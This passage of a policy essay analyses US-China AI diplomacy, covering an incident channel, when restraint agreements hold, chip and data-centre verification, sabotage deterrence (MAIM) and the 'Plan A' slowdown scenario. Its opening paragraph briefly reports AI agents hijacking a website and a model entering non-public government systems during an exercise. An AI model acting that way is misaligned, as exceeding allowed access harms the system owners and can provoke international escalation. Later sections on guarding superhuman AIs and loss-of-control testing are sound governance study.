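The channel would be most useful for keeping either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In spring 2026, rogue agents from OpenAI hijacked a German website. In June, during what was meant to be an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Germany and Australia are American allies, but if the same model had entered a Chinese government network, Beijing would have had to guess whether the United States had sent it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that rivals who already distrust each other could easily take such an incident for deliberate escalation.

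A warning helps only if the other side believes it, and a government that had ordered an attack could also claim the attack was an accident. The most convincing warning would arrive before the victim noticed anything and include enough technical detail to shut the intruder out. An attacker would not want to send such a warning, but an honest government may also be reluctant, because the details could reveal what its companies' most advanced models can do.

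EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. Both governments also depend on companies to notice incidents and report them quickly. Without arrangements for staffing, reporting and response, a warning might arrive too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

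Older channels between the two countries have often failed when relations were worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They find that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow in subject, and if both sides see some value in them. Even so, China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

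The channel will do little to slow the race. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Reporting accidents also does not reveal to a rival how advanced a country's unreleased models are, so the uncertainty from deployment lag would remain.

In theory, preventing accidental wars could encourage racing. In the earlier example of chicken, two racing projects do damage of 2 and each gets −1. If a hotline cut that damage to 1.4, each would get −0.4, which is better than the −0.5 a project gets by pacing while its rival races. Neither would then have a reason to give way, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. This is probably not a serious objection to the channel now, because neither government appears to be holding back its AI for fear of war.

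The planned exchanges about testing could eventually do more to change the race. Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that they might start by sharing non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could prevent even that. If each government learned that the other was testing for loss of control and worried about the results, it would have more reason to think an offer to hold back might succeed. That would matter if the two countries are in a stag hunt. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide the future of a tariff truce.

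## What would make an agreement to hold back last?

If the United States and China promised each other to slow down, each would fear that the other was secretly training a more capable AI and would be far ahead before anyone noticed. This is the commitment problem, in which a government cannot bind itself to keep a promise it may later want to break, and no court can force it to. An agreement can still last if neither side would gain by breaking it.

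### When cheating pays

Dasdan works out when the threat of a race is enough to hold an agreement together. Both sides pace until somebody detects cheating, and then both race forever. The agreement holds if

(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv.

An agreement to hold back can last only if the gain from cheating, G, is no larger than the expected later loss, which is ψ × v × δ/(1 − δ). G is what a side gains in one period by racing while the other holds back, and v is what each side loses in every later period once both are racing. ψ is the chance that inspectors or spies detect one period of cheating, and δ is the weight a side gives to the next period compared with this one.

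In the first payoff table, a project that races alone gets 0.25 instead of 0, and both get −0.5 if both race, so G is 0.25 and v is 0.5. If each period is a month, and there is a 10% chance each month that something else settles the race, then δ is 0.9. Each side then loses 0.5 × 9, or 4.5, if the agreement collapses.

| Average time to detect cheating | Chance of detection each month | Gain from a month of cheating | Expected later loss |
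|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1/3 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 24 months | 1/24 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Cheating is a good bet only if inspectors take more than 18 months, on average, to catch it. If the chance that the race will be settled rises to 50% a month, that threshold falls to two months. Inspectors therefore have to catch cheating faster as AI gets closer to being decisive.

In the formula, every month is the same, but the temptation to cheat may grow over time. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the threat of a race is what deters cheating, two companies can pace permanently only if both would rather pace together than race together at every level of capability they will later reach, not just when they sign the deal. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once it wanted missile defences more than it wanted the treaty.

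Dasdan also assumes there are no false alarms. If inspectors wrongly reported cheating in 1% of months, and every report set off a permanent race, an agreement would have only a 30% chance of lasting ten years even if nobody cheated. A real agreement would need a milder first response, such as another inspection.

### Checking chips and data centres

Most proposals for verifying an agreement start with the specialized chips that advanced AI needs in large numbers. Inspectors cannot see an algorithm, but they can look for the factories that make the chips and the buildings and power supplies needed to run them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving people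 free to use existing AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

The fullest study of what governments could check is by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford. They rate several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
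|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The fourth row covers the agreements that would slow a race. The last row gives reason to doubt that the pledge on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would last.

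The main difficulty in regulating data centres is that a government has to prove it is following the rules without revealing its secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest doing this in three steps. First, equipment in the data centre produces a short code for each piece of data and software it uses. The code reveals nothing about the data, but it will no longer match if anyone later substitutes different data. Next, the data go to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. Finally, software there confirms that the data match the codes, tests whether the computation broke any rules, and releases only the verdict.

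Some leading chips already have security features that could produce such codes. Adding new features would take years and probably need the help of Nvidia and Huawei. Rivals might not trust the result, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices attached to the data centre's network would be simpler to make and inspect. Harack and colleagues think developers might have them ready after as little as several months of focused work, though they say the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unknown.

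None of this equipment would reveal an undeclared data centre. Governments would rely on satellites, spies and records of chip sales and electricity use to find one. Human inspectors could start work sooner than new hardware, but they might steal secrets or miss violations, so Harack and colleagues would not rely on them alone. Exempting powerful gaming chips would make an agreement much easier to run, but would leave some AI work outside it.

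Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly, so their optimism does not depend on AI staying easy to monitor. But they are judging systems that nobody has yet built on this scale. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that government and industry set up test sites, prizes and a first fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American officials to use the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

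Time is probably a bigger obstacle to verifying an agreement than money. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right, a verification system that takes a few years to build could arrive too late, so governments would have to start building it before they had agreed on what to limit.

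### Threatening sabotage

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would respond by sabotaging any rival project that seemed about to give its owner lasting dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. It reduces the gain from cheating in Dasdan's condition, because the cheater loses its project before it can benefit from it.

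In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the proposal's critics. They argue that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground, AI companies have weak security and the chip supply is easy to interrupt. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be AI systems designing their successors without human help. They want rivals to discuss such limits in advance, agree on steps short of war and eventually add formal verification. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspectors, since a state that could prove its project was harmless would be less likely to be attacked.

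In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's progress to make the threat work. He points out that counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials because it had needed much less computing power than they expected. A government could also mistake a data centre built for ordinary cloud services for a threat and attack it. Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its methods, so the monitoring itself could raise tensions. A state that expected an attack might decide to strike first.

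Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. This is partly true, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on poor evidence. The critics also disagree with them about how fast AI could improve itself. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, argues that it could happen within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the process at months to years.

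Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may not give a state a reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, and both stopping and being sabotaged are worth 0. If it has a 10% chance of getting past the saboteurs, trying is worth 10. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend heavily to protect its project. It would stop if that spending outweighed the 10, or if restraint brought it something worth more than 10, such as access to advanced AI that others had developed safely. The threat of sabotage is therefore a better deterrent when a state would lose such benefits by continuing its project.

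### Merging the projects

Rivals that built AI together would have less reason to hurry, and if all of them merged, there would be no race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, combining five projects into two lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42% when information is public, enmity is 1 and maximum capability is 2.

States have pooled resources in areas close to their security before. Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded a few years after the Second World War. They consider joint projects easy to verify because the members run them together and can see how each project uses their contributions. But a member would also want to know that the others had no separate AI project at home. Checking that is as hard as checking any other limit on AI, so a joint project doesn't remove the need to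 search for hidden data centres.

The members would still have to decide how fast the joint project should go. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project run by the American government alone. It recommends that the project keep assessing whether it can control systems more capable than people, and remain able to abandon rapid development if it cannot. The staff and sponsors of a merged project could not point to a rival as a reason to continue, but they may still want to finish what they started, as those of the Manhattan Project did.

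The strongest objection to a single project is that it would have no competitor to check its power. Kokotajlo opposes a monopoly on advanced AI for this reason, whether a company or a president controls it. Britain's exclusion from American nuclear work in 1946 also shows that a partnership may not outlast the leaders who made it.

### Sharing the gains

A windfall clause leaves the projects separate but makes winning less valuable. In the earlier example from Bova and colleagues' model, two companies that pledge half the prize to good causes lower the risk of disaster from 42% to 28%. If they pledge all of it, the risk falls to zero, because neither company cares which of them wins and so neither has a reason to cut safety. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.60, because both value the good causes and no disaster destroys them.

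That payoff assumes that the companies consider giving the prize away to be 40% as bad as a disaster. They would still gain from a full pledge at any figure below 71%, or below 55% in a safer race with a maximum capability of 10 instead of 2. More generally, Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely have a strong reason to withdraw when they learn who is ahead.

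Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only when every competitor has joined, so that nobody has to sign first and hope that the others follow. Economists call this an assurance contract. The same device could help with an agreement to slow down, since a company that signed early would not have to slow down until its rivals had signed too.

The model is less convincing about a pledge of the entire prize. It treats each company's capability as fixed, so it cannot show whether investors would fund an AI whose profits they would not receive. A smaller pledge avoids this problem but leaves some of the danger. Governments also compete for more than money. China might welcome a share of American AI profits and still fear American military dominance. The United States could share access to AI as well as money, but that would help a rival catch up.

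### Plan A

The most detailed proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), combines several of these remedies. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this delay but does not predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the project's call for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries continue to develop AI slowly and safely.

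Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Under the deal, in the late 2020s, both governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. The planners estimate this would find 98.5% of the chips. Both countries then move these chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect.

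In the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. The companies pause in the middle of the decade, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Those AIs then help researchers work out how to make superintelligence safe, under close guard in case they are unsafe. If the problem is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

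Plan A depends less on catching every cheat than would an agreement backed only by the threat of a race. The planners assume that each side will hide as many chips as it can, but estimate that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They do not want the deal to go on indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small hidden project build dangerous AI, and because arms control agreements often collapse. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

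These numbers are uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The plan could also help a cheater, because companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train AI so that outsiders can check their safety and competitors can catch up. The people running a hidden project could read the same publications and use their few chips on the best ideas.

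The plan also tries to make a collapse of the deal less dangerous. After several years of slow development, the world would have far more chips. Kokotajlo thinks a new race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the one the deal had stopped, so it would go even faster. He therefore wants the data centres built under the agreement to be destroyed if it breaks down. Each country would be able to destroy the other's new computing power, but would lose its own. Both sides would therefore be worse off if they left the deal, which adds to the later loss in Dasdan's condition.

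Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance, and that Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones, the American regulation might slow China somewhat even before China agreed to anything.

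### Why rivals might refuse

Verification can show whether a country is keeping to a deal, but it doesn't make the deal attractive. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A would appeal to China because it offers access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those are the terms Washington would be least likely to accept, but Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment.

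China may not want even the generous version. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rising power probably wouldn't accept such intrusive inspections because of an American lead of perhaps eight months. China is ahead in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders may not believe that falling behind in AI would be fatal. The planners reply that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is probably right, but it means that whichever country is ahead at a given time may refuse.

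Plan A also has no procedure for settling disputes, according to the same critique. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until both countries ban it. Governments might hesitate to give a rival power over their economies under such vague rules. A country that depended less on AI might even destroy both sides' computing power to gain an advantage. One of the planners replied that case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and invited readers to suggest better rules.

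Dasdan is pessimistic about any agreement on AI. Dasdan rates AI on eight conditions for cooperation and finds most of them worse than they were for the successful treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Dasdan also points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks on regulating them. But the ratings are one writer's judgements, and any agreement would be hard to keep during a war.

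Others fear that a successful agreement would do harm. If governments decide who may buy advanced chips, they also decide who may compete. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect intervention to protect the profits of established companies. Plan A would address this by making those companies publish their methods. That would help new competitors, but it would also help Chinese ones, which is part of what Friedman expects Washington to reject.

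Plan A could also give governments access to most of what people do with AI. According to the LessWrong critique, only about a millionth of the computing power the plan would allow comes with a guarantee that AI companies will keep no record of users' conversations. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run privately. One of the planners replied that the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private use, and that a race would concentrate power even more. A reader then asked why the two governments would choose the version with privacy if they could agree on one without it. Neither the planners nor their critics have a good answer, and the worry is serious in a deal that needs the Chinese government's consent.

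IFP warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth, and that governments might misuse the powers they would need. As a compromise, it proposes that governments set limits in advance on specific kinds of automated AI research and act only if companies cross them. Companies would then have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. Governments would have less power than under Plan A, at least until a company crossed a limit. But IFP doesn't know how long governments would then have to act, and they could not apply the limits to a rival without the verification equipment they have yet to build.
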